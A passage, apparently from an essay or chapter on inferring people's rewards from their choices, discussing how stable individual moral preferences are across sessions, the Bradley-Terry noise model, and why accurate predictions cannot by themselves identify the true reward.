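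On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. A smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024), had found similar rates. Its participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks and changed 10–18% of their answers to the controversial ones.

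This doesn't yet show that anyone's weights changed. A person with fixed weights who chooses by softmax also varies her answers, especially when the options are close in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, rates of 6% and 20% correspond to ordinary reward gaps of about 2.8 and 1.4.

Better evidence comes from fitting a separate linear model to each session and comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement between two sessions fell slightly as the interval between them grew (a correlation of −0.12), which would not be expected from noise alone. So the weights seem to drift, but for most people the drift over two weeks is small compared with the noise.

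Some people's choices are harder to predict than others'. Keswani and colleagues divided participants by whether their repeated answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. The 147 who were stable in both respects came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable in both kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For that group, a network trained on one session also became less accurate as they answered more questions, and the decline was significant for three of the four sessions tested.

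Someone who uses fewer features in the fifth session may have worked out what she thinks, or she may be tired, and a learner can't tell which from her choices alone. It should rely on her latest answers in the first case and her earliest in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learners need people's reasons as well as their choices, though stated reasons bring their own difficulties.

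Two weeks is also a short time, and every session asked the same kind of question, so these sessions don't show whether a person's weights carry over to another setting. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The people, questions and responses all differed between these datasets, so the reversal could mean that different people have different tastes, or that the same people want jokes in one setting and not in another. Only the second explanation would be a problem for a learner that applies one person's weights to unseen states.

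### What accurate predictions can't settle

If someone gives her usual answer to a hard comparison 80% of the time, even a model with exactly the right reward can't predict her answer to that comparison with more than 80% accuracy. Conversely, a formula with the wrong structure reached a correlation of 0.97 for the ellipses. An accuracy figure therefore means little without an estimate of the person's consistency, and even with that estimate, it can't single out one reward.

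Comparisons on which the candidate explanations disagree are much more useful. If colour and texture contribute additively to the reward, the original guide should pick a spotted green mushroom over a solid green one as often as a spotted red one over a solid red one, about 73% of the time with β = 1. If the two frequencies differ, her choices don't fit an additive reward with constant noise. Elimination by aspects also predicts equal frequencies, because the shared colour drops out, but its predictions differ from the additive model's when a third mushroom is added to the patch. Agrawal and colleagues designed their follow-up experiments around comparisons on which the explanations disagreed, and Atun and colleagues classified people using only the choices on which the strategies conflicted.

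Even a model that passes every such test may have learned a person's shortcut rather than what she wants. Suppose a participant in the job-candidate experiment always chooses by the most important score and looks at the next one only to break a tie. A linear reward with weights of 100, 10 and 1 predicts all her choices. This reward ranks a candidate with scores of 6, 2 and 2 above one with 5, 8 and 8, although under the weights she was asked to use, the second candidate has the higher total, 39 to 24.
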